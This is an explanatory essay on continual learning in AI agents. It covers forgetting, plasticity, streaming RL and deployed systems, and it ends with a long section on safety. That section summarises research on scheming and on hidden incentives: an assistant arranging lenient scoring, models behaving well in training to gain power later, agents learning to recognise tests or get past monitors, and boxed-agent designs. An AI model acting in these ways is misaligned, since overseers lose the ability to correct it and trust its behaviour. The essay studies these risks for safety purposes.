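Patel sets out a similar case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before he argues against it. He estimates that models are a million times less efficient than people at learning from data during training. But a developer pays for training once and spreads the expense over billions of conversations, so the important measure is how quickly the model learns within a conversation. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If six months of experience fitted into the context, the model might not need to change its weights.

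Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, predicting that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims more cautiously that language models would transform the world even if they never learnt continually, which could be true even if Lambert is wrong.

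Sharing one set of weights among all users also saves much computation. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel roughly estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it is writing more than about 2,400 texts at once. A large company could have enough requests to run its own version efficiently, but one person with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing power for each answer.

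The persistent-session results support using notes to retain information, although agents were slow to correct outdated notes. The results give less support for using notes to retain skills, because experience helped the research agents start faster but didn't make them noticeably better at improving a solution.

### Can a skill be written down?

Patel imagines a queue of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each tries to play it, then leaves notes for the next. He argues that no set of notes, however long the queue, would let the next beginner play well at the first attempt.

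A language model isn't a beginner at most of what its users want, though. It is like a trained saxophonist who has joined a new band and can learn from a note that the band repeats the second verse. The example of the beginner is convincing only for skills that the model's training left out. The two sides probably differ mainly on how many of those skills an ordinary job requires.

Patel also objects that a context can't grow forever, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. Notes are a kind of compression too, and LaMer's agents did better with short reflections than with full records of their attempts. But notes can hold only what the agent can put into words. Someone who recognises a colleague by her walk, for example, would struggle to write a description that let a stranger do the same.

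Another objection concerns training a network to predict text that people have written, which is how language models get most of their abilities. Suppose we record a program learning Breakout, from its first random moves to expert play, while its weights change a million times. We then train a second network to predict the program's moves, and freeze its weights. The second network may well copy a beginner or an expert. To copy the *learning*, it would have to reproduce, in the temporary signals that pass through its fixed layers, what the first program achieved through a million weight changes. A computer with unlimited power could find the learning algorithm behind the recording, but a real network can represent only what its layers can compute.

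Similarly, a model that imitates mathematicians may reproduce a mathematician's daily work without reproducing the years in which she became one. If a developer removed all linear algebra from the training text and then put a textbook on the subject into the model's context, the model would read the last chapter with the same weights as the first. A student would need months with the book, and she would understand it by the end because her brain had changed.

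The usual answer is that the model can write as it reads. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a long chain of written reasoning allows far more steps than a single pass through the network. The model could explain matrices to itself, then use that explanation to work out what an eigenvector is, and reinforcement learning could reward explanations that help. A sceptic will reply that the explanation is only more text, which the same few layers must process again every time the model uses it. Argument alone can't settle this, and a proper test would require training a large model from scratch on data that excludes linear algebra.

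The argument from imitation is weaker against agents that were not trained by imitation alone. The RL² network, which was trained on reward, shows that fixed weights can contain a real learning procedure. But that procedure was used to find out which slot machine pays best, which is much easier than learning a new branch of mathematics.

### A world larger than the agent

Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is so large that an agent's approximations of it need continual updating. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base this argument on their version of the "big world" hypothesis, which Elelimy and colleagues also rely on. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the conclusion because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

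The hypothesis gives a good reason for an agent to keep changing something, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change. An agent can cope with a changing timetable by looking up today's train times. To conclude from the size of the world that the weights must change, we also have to assume that some changes are too numerous for the agent's notes, or of a kind that notes can't capture.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, defend a narrower claim about agents that can't reach the best possible policy with the capacity and computing time they have, but that still receive a reliable reward after deployment. Their argument covers a recommendation system, which keeps receiving data on what people click, but not a checkers program that has solved the game, since more learning wouldn't improve its play.

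They give four reasons why such an agent's situation keeps changing. Its own actions alter the world, as when recommendations change people's tastes. Other things change without it, such as the seasons or wear on a robot's joints. The people in charge may revise its goals. And it will meet situations that its training never included. They argue that an agent that ignores its reward signal is giving up performance for no good reason.

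An alternative is to retrain the agent periodically. Behdin and colleagues concede that this is a way of learning under their definition, which they take from Abel and colleagues, but they object that people outside the agent decide when and how it happens.

How much an agent loses by keeping its weights fixed between retrainings depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose its score drops by 1 point a week after each retraining. It loses 6 points on average if it is retrained every 12 weeks, and half a point if it is retrained every week. An agent that adapted instantly would therefore score at most half a point higher on average than one retrained weekly. The case for learning after deployment is strongest where conditions change faster than a developer can respond, or where each agent faces different changes, as when a thousand robots' joints wear differently and each robot would need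 its own retraining.

Behdin and colleagues also accept that an agent could in principle learn through its context, without changing its weights. They doubt whether a finite context is enough for the agent to explore and to work out which of its past actions brought a reward, and they call this an open question.

### Forgetting

Changing the weights is risky because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. Training on something new changes weights that older abilities depend on, so those abilities can vanish. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. According to Transformer, they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and still see it in large language models.

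More capacity doesn't remove the problem. In *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Anand and Precup (2023) point out that it arises even when an agent keeps a table with a separate entry for every state. Suppose a delivery robot gives a road a value of 10 when it is open and 2 when roadworks close it. If the robot keeps adjusting its estimate at a constant rate, the entry will fall to 2 during the roadworks, and the robot will have to relearn the 10 when the road reopens. If the rate shrinks towards zero, the entry will settle at an average of the two, which is wrong whether the road is open or closed. This trade-off between adapting to change and retaining what was learned is called the *stability–plasticity dilemma*.

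Developers have partial remedies. They can mix old training data with the new, which helps but makes each update take more compute. Or they can freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights on top of it (*low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA). Google lets its business customers adapt Gemini models this way. In February 2026 Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, a method in which a second network produces the extra weights directly from a document, without the usual training run. Such additions work well for small changes, but Transformer reports that they can't handle large changes in skill.

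### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also fail in the opposite way, through *loss of plasticity*. After long training on changing data, it may become worse at learning anything new. This is a problem even if the network doesn't need to remember the old tasks.

The best-known demonstration is *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, who published a later version in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell two kinds of photograph apart, then another two kinds, and so on for 2,000 tasks. It got 89 per cent right on an early task but 77 per cent on the last, which is about how well a simple linear model does. Each task used different kinds of photograph, so forgetting can't explain the decline. It happens partly because some of the network's units end up giving the same output whatever the input, which makes them useless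 and very hard to correct.

A fresh network has no such units, since its weights are small and random. *Continual backpropagation* keeps adding a little of that freshness during training:

1. After each ordinary update, the program estimates how useful every hidden unit is.
2. It picks out the least useful units, at a very low rate.
3. It gives each of them new random incoming weights, and sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb the rest of the network.
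4. It protects the new unit for a while, because a unit with outgoing weights of zero would otherwise look useless and lose its place at once.

The measure of usefulness is a running average of

size of the unit's output × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

A unit scores low if its output is close to zero or if its outgoing weights are small. With 1,000 units and a replacement rate of 0.0001 per step, the program replaces one unit every ten steps.

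In the Sequoia Capital episode, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The algorithm doesn't support that strong a claim, because Dohare and colleagues designed it to preserve the ability to learn rather than existing knowledge. A unit that matters only for a task the agent hasn't met lately may have a low score, and replacing it would make the agent forget faster. The algorithm would have to be combined with some way of protecting old knowledge.

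### Fast and slow estimates

Anand and Precup's answer to the dilemma is to give the agent two value functions and add them together:

V(s) = P(s) + T(s)

P is the *permanent* estimate, which changes slowly, and T is the *transient* one, which changes fast. The idea comes from a theory that the brain's hippocampus picks up details quickly while its neocortex builds general knowledge slowly.

At every step, the agent computes the ordinary temporal-difference error from V and uses it to correct only T. When the task changes, it moves P slightly towards V and resets T to zero. In the delivery example, P starts at 10 and T at 0. During the roadworks, T falls to −8, so V is 2, the correct value. When the road reopens, P moves by a twentieth of the gap, from 10 to 9.6, and T resets to zero. The robot's first estimate for the open road is then 9.6, whereas ordinary temporal-difference learning would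 start from 2.

Anand and Precup prove that, if tasks arrive at random and the agent stores its values in a table, P converges to the average value across tasks. If closures occur in one period out of ten, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. This is a good starting guess for most periods. It is much too high during a closure, but T can correct it.

In the original algorithm, someone has to tell the agent when a task has ended. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026) notes that P can instead be updated every fixed number of steps, with T shrinking or returning to zero after each update. The agent still consolidates what it has learnt and clears part of its memory at regular intervals, but the timing no longer depends on the outside world. These intervals seem somewhat like the segments that people's minds impose on a film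 of someone washing dishes.

The 2026 paper also lets P and T use different descriptions of the state. In one test, an agent walks along a row of seven squares with a reward at each end, and the sizes of the rewards change every 50 episodes. P used the colours of the squares and T used the brightness of the light. This agent adjusted within five episodes of each change, faster than agents that used every feature for everything. But Anand and Precup had tied the brightness to where the reward was, so this split of features helped the agent a great deal from the start. For larger problems they replace T with a method that works directly on raw observations, and they report that it beat strong competing methods on image-based tasks and on the survival game Craftax-Classic.

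Google has tried similar ideas in language models. In its Titans design, a small memory module changes its weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. A later approach, Nested Learning, updates different layers at different rates. Its test model, HOPE, did better than standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. The benchmarks also didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less.

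### Learning from each step once

Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms need a store of past steps or a batch of finished rollouts before they can update. A *streaming* agent learns from each step as it happens, then discards it. This suits a cheap device with little memory, or a business that doesn't want an agent to keep records of its customers.

*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) found that older streaming methods often failed with deep networks, as did standard algorithms such as PPO and SAC when they had to learn from one step at a time. Its remedy, Stream-X, keeps inputs and rewards on a steady scale, stabilises the signals inside the network and limits the size of each update. One version, running on a microcontroller (a tiny computer found in household gadgets), learnt to play the video game Pong from screen images.

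Streaming wastes data because the agent can't go back to a rare event and learn from it again. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, try to get more out of each step by also training the agent to predict its own later internal representations. Simply adding this objective made training unstable because consecutive steps are so alike, so they changed how the updates combine. The corrected version beat earlier streaming methods on three sets of games and still ran on a few processor cores. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) combines streaming with continual backpropagation to study robots that must adapt.

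With streaming, an agent learns without waiting for a batch, so its updates no longer need to happen at episode boundaries. The boundaries can still serve their other purposes. For example, a game of Pong still ends and restarts, even when the agent is learning on a small computer.

### Work that nobody can rerun

An agent that learns on the job needs to know which of its actions helped. With GRPO, it learns this by comparing many attempts from the same starting point. Patel argues that this kind of success depends as much on whether a task can be repeated as on whether someone can check the result. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but not of a court case, an election campaign or a young company, where a single attempt may also take years to produce a result.

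Patel concludes that models will have to learn much more from much less experience. That would help, but there are other ways to judge an action without repeating the situation.

A value function is the oldest way to judge an action before the final outcome is known. Suppose an agent working on a lawsuit puts the chance of winning at 40 per cent, and after it finds a new witness the estimate rises to 55. The rise is evidence that finding the witness was a good move, long before the verdict. Behdin and colleagues suggest this for rewards that come too late to trace back to an action. But an agent that has seen few cases through to the end will have poor estimates.

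Agents can also learn by comparing many different situations, even if they meet each one only once. No two lawsuits are the same, but an AI that worked on 10,000 of them could learn that a certain kind of settlement offer tends to fail. This needs far more data than comparing identical cases, because most of the variation in results comes from differences between the cases. Widely used models might encounter enough cases, if their developers could use the data. Comparing cases this way would not help with events that happen only a few times a century.

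Simulators are a third possibility. Better coding models will make it cheaper to copy websites and office software, but a jury or a market is harder to copy. Finally, developers may not need to train on unrepeatable work if practice on millions of repeatable tasks teaches a model to learn quickly from whatever it encounters. Patel describes this as the bet that the leading companies are making. ORBIT's success on two unfamiliar games slightly supports this idea, but Mastermind is far simpler than running a company.

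### What developers have put into use

Behdin and colleagues describe two commercial systems that keep learning from their users. Cursor Tab suggests the next edit to programmers as they type and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developer takes one and a half to two hours to collect users' reactions to the current model, update the weights with them and release the new version. A model trained this way showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

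That is a real improvement, but the figures don't show how much of it came from frequent updates. A single round of training on users' reactions might have achieved much of it.

Cursor Tab also shows that continual learning can coexist with episodes. Its weights keep changing after deployment, but each reward depends only on whether the suggestion was a good one to show, and nothing that happens later counts. In effect, every suggestion is a one-step episode. Training doesn't need repeated attempts at the same request, because it can compare results across hundreds of millions of different requests.

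The taxi service Lyft is a better example for Ray. In 2021 it introduced a system that matches drivers with passengers and keeps revising its value estimates as results come in. Sending a driver across town changes which matches are possible afterwards, and Lyft never resets the cars' positions, so the system learns from one continuous sequence of events. Behdin and colleagues report that it brought in over 30 million dollars of additional revenue a year and shortened waiting times. However, it isn't a language model, and it makes only one kind of decision.

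Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said in 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. The published evidence does not yet support Douglas's prediction. In August 2026 Patel still wrote about continual learning as something yet to arrive. He has long been a sceptic on this point, but none of the results above contradicts him.

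The word "satisfying" is open to interpretation. If notes count as learning, Gemini 4 Argon's performance in the simulated workplaces might satisfy some people. The forecast could instead mean a general-purpose language model that learns new skills from daily use by updating its weights, and keeps its old ones. No developer has publicly shown such a model, though a company could have one without disclosing it.

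### Ten properties in one agent

Meinert and colleagues give a more systematic picture of what is missing. Their list of ten desirable properties, of which the first supplied the test for a substantive boundary, runs as follows:

1. It learns throughout one unbroken life, with no resets and no signals that mark out its tasks.
2. It keeps useful abilities and stays able to learn.
3. It works within fixed limits on storage, model size and computation.
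4. It spends little computation on easy problems and more on hard ones.
5. It chooses what to observe and how closely.
6. It remembers for a lifetime and can credit an action whose results come much later.
7. It picks up knowledge and skills before any reward makes them useful.
8. It learns a model of the world that predicts what its actions would lead to.
9. It weighs delays, risks and competing goals against one another.
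10. It builds large plans from smaller ones and can pursue several at once.

Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that shows all ten properties in a single agent. Existing methods may fully satisfy one or several of them, but that doesn't show that all ten can coexist. For example, an agent might keep its old abilities by storing a separate network for every task, which would break the limit on storage.

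Five of the nine authors work at FractalBrain, a London company in this field that benefits if readers believe the problem is important and unsolved. The paper also proposes its own benchmark. However, the authors acknowledge that they examined only a selection of existing work and that an agent might learn continually without having every property.

Only the first of the ten rules out episodes. Researchers can study the other nine in agents that restart every few minutes, and mostly do. But as evidence that all ten work together, Meinert and colleagues would accept only results from an agent that had never been reset.

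## What do episode boundaries do for safety?

An agent that learns continually without episode boundaries could be harder to keep safe, because each function of a boundary can also restrain an agent whose training has gone wrong. Cutting off the return limits which consequences training rewards. Resetting the world undoes damage, at least in a simulator. Clearing memory removes bad ideas along with good ones, and updating the agent only at boundaries can give developers a fixed system to test.

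The return cutoff matters for safety because it removes incentives for plans that benefit the agent only after the cutoff. Suppose a manager scores an office assistant's work at the end of each day. The assistant could spend an hour today arranging for a more lenient colleague to do the scoring next week. If the return stops at the end of the day, training counts the lost hour but not next week's higher scores, so it discourages the plan. If next week's scores also count, training may encourage it. Gaining money, access or influence over overseers often works the same way, lowering reward at first and raising it later.

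The cutoff also leaves slow damage out of the return. In his comment to Hubinger, Ray mentioned robot-arm movements that cause no accident but wear the arm out faster than other movements. If the arm fails after 10,000 episodes, the returns from earlier episodes don't include the failure. The designer can add a penalty for wear, but only after noticing the problem. A short return therefore weakens an agent's incentive to avoid slow damage as well as its incentive to scheme.

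### Two meanings of "episode"

The argument about incentives works only if the cutoff is where the designer thinks it is. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *incentivised episode* is the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to optimise. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit that the designers reward and choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

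Carlsmith gives the example of training that runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023. The incentivised episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no change to the weights can depend on anything that happens after training ends.

An agent that keeps learning for ten years has no episode boundary to limit its incentives to outcomes within six months. A discount factor can still keep its incentives short-term, but an average-reward objective removes that limit too.

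The intuitive episode can also be too short. Carlsmith explains that the usual training method encourages a language model to use its computation at one token to help predict later ones. A designer who called each token of the model's text an episode might wrongly conclude that training never rewards the model for thinking ahead.

Even a correctly placed cutoff doesn't determine which goals a model will learn. Suppose we train a model to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows. It could learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible within the window, or as many as possible ever. Both goals may earn the same reward, and training might produce the longer-term one because it is simpler. Carlsmith compares this to evolution. It has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for their effects in a trillion years, yet some people care about effects that distant.

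The longer-term goal might earn the model more reward. A company could reward a model today for decisions that seem likely to raise profits over many years, and caring about those profits might be the best way to earn that reward. Carlsmith still counts this as a goal beyond the episode, because training updates respond only to what happens within the episode. His main concern is that a model with such a goal might behave well in training to gain power later.

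### How incentives leak across a boundary

Carlsmith also imagines an agent that each day can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode and the return counts only that day's points, taking is worth 1 and giving is worth nothing. With LaMer's cross-episode return at its default setting of 0.6, giving would be worth 6, so training would directly encourage it. Some algorithms learn to give even when their return includes only the current day.

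Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with very small learners. They worried about systems that improve their scores by changing the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately if its least predictable readers leave.

In their simplest experiment, a program has to predict two random numbers at every step. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. The program can therefore make its next prediction easier by accepting a larger error now. A program trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to do this, because each update was based only on the current error.

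Population-based training runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, then slightly changes every learner's settings, such as its learning rate.

A second experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
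|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which makes each step its own episode as far as the return is concerned. The agent is therefore supposed to ignore the future, so it should defect.

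| Training procedure | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that reinforces rewarded actions | Defected, as intended |
| REINFORCE with population-based training | Often cooperated, especially with large populations and frequent selection |
| REINFORCE inside a second REINFORCE loop that added up rewards over several steps | Cooperated, but only when the outer loop covered more than one step |
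| Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action | Cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs |

Population-based training favours cooperation because each learner's earlier choices affect its later rewards. Learners that usually cooperate receive rewards of about 0, while those that usually defect receive about −0.5. The method therefore copies the cooperators, even though each learner's own updates push it to defect.

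Q-learning involves no selection between learners, but it can misestimate the value of each action. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would correctly prefer to defect. But when the agent is mostly defecting, its defections usually follow other defections and earn −0.5, and when it is mostly cooperating, its acts of cooperation usually follow others and earn 0. The estimates for the two actions can then end up about equal, and the agent may keep cooperating.

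Krueger and colleagues largely prevented these effects by rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. Small populations with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The remedy also failed in a simulated news service. In this simulation, showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the service's recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster.

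These experiments show that leaks are possible, but not how common they are. Krueger and colleagues deliberately made the two small tests so simple that a learner would find any incentive its training revealed. The tests also had no world reset between steps. If a reset had erased the previous choice, cooperating would have gained the agent nothing. A language model that trains on separate maths problems is close to that safer case, but an agent is not close to it if it trains on a phone that keeps files from earlier episodes.

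Developers can also create an outer loop of selection without meaning to. Cursor Tab's reward covers a single suggestion, but if its developer chose between versions by how many customers renewed their subscriptions, the choice would depend on each version's effects over months. Carlsmith notes that such loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. That seems likely when a company compares only a few dozen versions, since gradient descent adjusts the weights many thousands of times.

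### An agent in a locked room

One design makes the return cutoff physical. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted to stop a very capable agent from taking over the world in order to control its own reward. They call their proposal BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence, and each episode works like this:

1. A human operator enters a room with the computer that runs the agent, starts the episode, and the door locks. The walls block every known way for information to get out.
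2. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator responds with text and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The agent chooses its text to maximise the reward for this episode alone.
4. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all the remaining steps earn 0. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button.

Suppose the agent works out how to persuade the operator to give it control of a bank. The operator can't hand over control until the door opens, and by then the agent's rewards for the episode are final, so the plan can't increase them, however intelligent the agent is.

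BoMAI keeps its whole history between episodes, and the outside world continues to change. It therefore relies on the return cutoff, not on clearing its memory or resetting the world. It also doesn't control exploration, because a human mentor chooses the actions for entire episodes when there seems to be enough to learn. These episodes become rarer over time.

The agent also has to *believe* that outside events can't affect its reward, and the locked door alone doesn't ensure this. The agent might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that a process the operator starts after leaving could alter that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the true theory does.

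Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory in which the outside world stands still until the door opens needs less memory than one that tracks the outside world throughout. If each extra memory cell halves a theory's starting weight, a theory that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight.

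They prove that, with a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably settle on harmless theories from some episode onwards. The proof assumes that:

- the true theory of the world is among those the agent considers;
- any sufficiently accurate theory that gives the agent a reason to interfere with the outside world needs more memory than the true one;
- no information leaves the room while the door is closed;
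- nobody has tampered with the computer.

The memory assumption is plausible but unproven. Cohen and colleagues support it with evidence that successful game-playing agents use more memory in larger environments, which is only loosely related. The proof doesn't specify how many episodes the agent needs before it becomes safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, offers only informal arguments about the period before that. Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world under a huge number of theories.

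Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. They consider this a manageable failure, because operators can discover a faulty answer and come back better prepared. But someone might act on bad advice before anyone discovers the fault.

The design also rules out much of the work people want persistent agents to do. An assistant that sends an email halfway through a task is in contact with the outside world while it can still earn rewards. The reply may affect those rewards, so the agent has an incentive to influence someone outside.

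### Exploring goals as well as means

Hubinger replied to Ray that merging exploration within and across episodes wouldn't produce *objective exploration*, a third kind that designers also need. In objective exploration, an agent tries to find out whether its goal is the one its designers intended. An agent won't do this by default, though it will explore to find better ways of achieving its goal, which Hubinger calls *capability exploration*.

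Hubinger gives the example of an agent trained to reach the end of a maze. If every training maze has a green arrow at the end, the agent may learn to look for green arrows instead. In a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it will explore efficiently until it finds the arrow. It has no reason to try both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which is right. Getting better at this kind of exploration makes the agent more capable but leaves its goal wrong, a combination Hubinger considers the most worrying.

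Removing episode boundaries wouldn't change that. An agent that stays in the maze permanently has more reason to map the corridors, because it can use the map for longer, but no more reason to question the arrow. Hubinger thinks designers will need to add something else, perhaps something like *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it.

Rohin Shah had suggested an answer in the earlier discussion. An agent that is uncertain about its objective will explore possible goals, just as it explores corridors, because the information is valuable. Suppose reaching the right place earns a reward of 10, and finding out which place the designers meant reduces the reward by 2. An agent that thinks the arrow and the end are equally likely to be the goal expects 5 if it guesses and 8 if it checks first, so it checks. If it is certain that the goal is the arrow, it goes straight there,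 because checking would only lower its expected reward from 10 to 8.

This works if the agent starts with suitable uncertainty about its objective, as Shah acknowledged. Hubinger replied that it isn't obvious how to build such an agent, how to verify that one has been built, or which objectives it should consider possible. If the agent assigns zero probability to the possibility that its objective is to reach the end of the maze, no evidence can change that. Shah seems right about what a well-designed agent would do, but ordinary training seems far from guaranteeing such an agent, as Hubinger argued.

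World resets are a partial substitute. Designers can place the agent in thousands of mazes where the arrow and the end are far apart, and reward it only for reaching the end. This corrects the goal even if the agent never doubts it, provided the designers have thought of the right mazes. In one continuous life without resets, situations that would expose a wrong goal may be rare, and the agent's choices partly determine whether they occur.

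### Testing a system that keeps changing

When a conversation ends and the program deletes its context, any strange conclusion the model reached disappears. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post in Subramani and Arike's *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, points out that persistent memory removes this protection. An agent that reconsiders its goals can save its conclusions, and copies that share its memory can adopt them. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, similarly argues that alignment becomes a property of the continuing system instead of a single run. He has tested only a simulated organism with a very small controller, not the kind of agent he proposes.

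Lasting changes also make safety tests go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests, then learns from users for months until the results no longer describe the system in use. Security researchers legitimately discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting those flaws. Users who object to its refusals usually turn out to have good reasons, so it refuses less often. It might also forget its safety training, because the weights that make it refuse harmful requests are among those that keep changing.

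Many existing techniques for evaluation and alignment also assume a single, static base model, according to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference keynote. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues add that this can be a problem even if the weights stay fixed, since growing contexts and saved notes also alter behaviour.

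Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to repeat the tests after every change when systems adapt often and separately for each user. If a million customers each had an assistant that changed daily, a developer would have 365 million versions to test in a year. Researchers have therefore proposed or discussed other approaches.

| Approach | Discussed by | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test the deployed agent at regular intervals | Subramani and Arike | It takes a lot of resources |
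| Retest when the agent has drifted a set distance from the tested version | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Nobody has a mature way to set the limit |
| Simulate long use before release, and pause learning at intervals for tests | Pacchiardi and colleagues | Real use may lead somewhere the simulation didn't |
| Train a monitor to forecast how new experience will change the agent | Pacchiardi and colleagues | Small differences may grow unpredictably |
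| Let the agent learn inside the company and release tested snapshots | Subramani and Arike | The company still uses the untested versions |
| Pause learning or roll it back when a monitor detects trouble | Pacchiardi and colleagues | Rollback can't undo actions outside the system |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also objects to frequent testing because the agent may learn from the tests and become good at passing them. Testers can prevent the agent from learning directly from a test by testing a copy with learning switched off, then deleting the copy. But if developers keep versions that pass and roll back those that fail, they create an outer loop of selection like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Over many rounds, this selection could favour versions that recognise a test and behave differently in it.

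Simulated use has limits too. Subramani and Arike doubt that developers can recreate months of memories in which one real event led to another. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare forecasting an agent's behaviour to forecasting the weather, where tiny differences can grow until prediction fails. An agent may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, so a thousand simulations that end in a good one don't rule out a bad one. They consider the severity of both problems an open question that researchers can start to study on existing systems.

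One proposed remedy is to stop an agent from accumulating experience for longer than forecasts are reliable. If forecasts were reliable for 30 days, for example, the agent might have to stop learning or discard some experience after that. This would reintroduce something like an episode boundary for safety reasons, even if the agent worked better without one.

Rollback requires saved versions of the agent. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so hourly copies of one agent would fill 360 terabytes in a month. Storing only the changes would take less space. Subramani and Arike also discuss preventing bad updates by letting an agent learn from an output only after a monitor approves it. They don't expect this to make agents much less capable. However, an attacker could still teach the agent something dangerous through many lessons that each look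 harmless. An agent that learns from the monitor's verdicts is also, in effect, training to get past it.

Continual learning could also make some safety work easier. Developers could correct a fault soon after it appears in use. If the agent stores what it learns as text, people and monitoring programs can read it. A later post in the series, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, favours research that shifts learning from the weights towards text. One drawback of text is that an agent could copy its notes to another machine more easily than its weights.

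Subramani and Arike think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents whose weights can change without limit. But they expect open-source versions to appear once continual learning is widespread, and if those are much more capable, other developers may feel pressure to release their own.
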